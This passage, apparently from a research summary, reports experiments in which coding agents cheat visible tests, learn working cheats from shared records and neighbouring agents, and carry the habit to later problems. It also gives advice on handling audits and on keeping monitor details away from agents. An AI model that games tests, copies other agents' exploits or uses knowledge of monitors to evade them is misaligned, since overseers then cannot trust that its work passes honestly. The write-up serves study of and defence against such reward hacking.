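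Agents cheat partly because acceptance looks to them like permission. When Vaid told agents working alone, which had seen no cheat, that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. The record also shows agents how to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Agents can therefore still learn the method from a rejected cheat, even though the rejection removes the apparent permission.

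The habit could carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%), so starting a new conversation may reduce the carryover.

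Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. The cheating rate among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

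Most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and in the main team experiments agents could only fail or cheat on every problem. Cheating rates would probably be lower on tasks with an honest solution. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

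### What to tell agents about an audit

It is probably safest to share that a test is faulty and that the rule still applies. In Vaid's experiments, this kind of warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. The warning therefore needs to reach the other agents before the system accepts the cheat, and Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

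The exploit should go to whoever repairs the verifier, as in the loops of Zhong and colleagues, and not to other agents doing the same work, because they might copy it. Changing the label isn't enough to prevent copying. When Vaid removed the labels but left the cheating code and the sentence about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still copied the code, compared with 81 when the labels were present. The obvious next experiment is to remove the rejected code from the shared record, which Vaid leaves for future work.

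Agents also have little need to know how the auditor found the cheat. Hochberg recommends that public incident reports leave out details of monitors that a model could use to evade them. The same caution applies inside a company, where agents may be able to read old audit reports. Outside researchers need those details to judge the quality of an audit, so a developer could share them directly with the researchers and keep them out of the files, shared memories and training data that its agents use.
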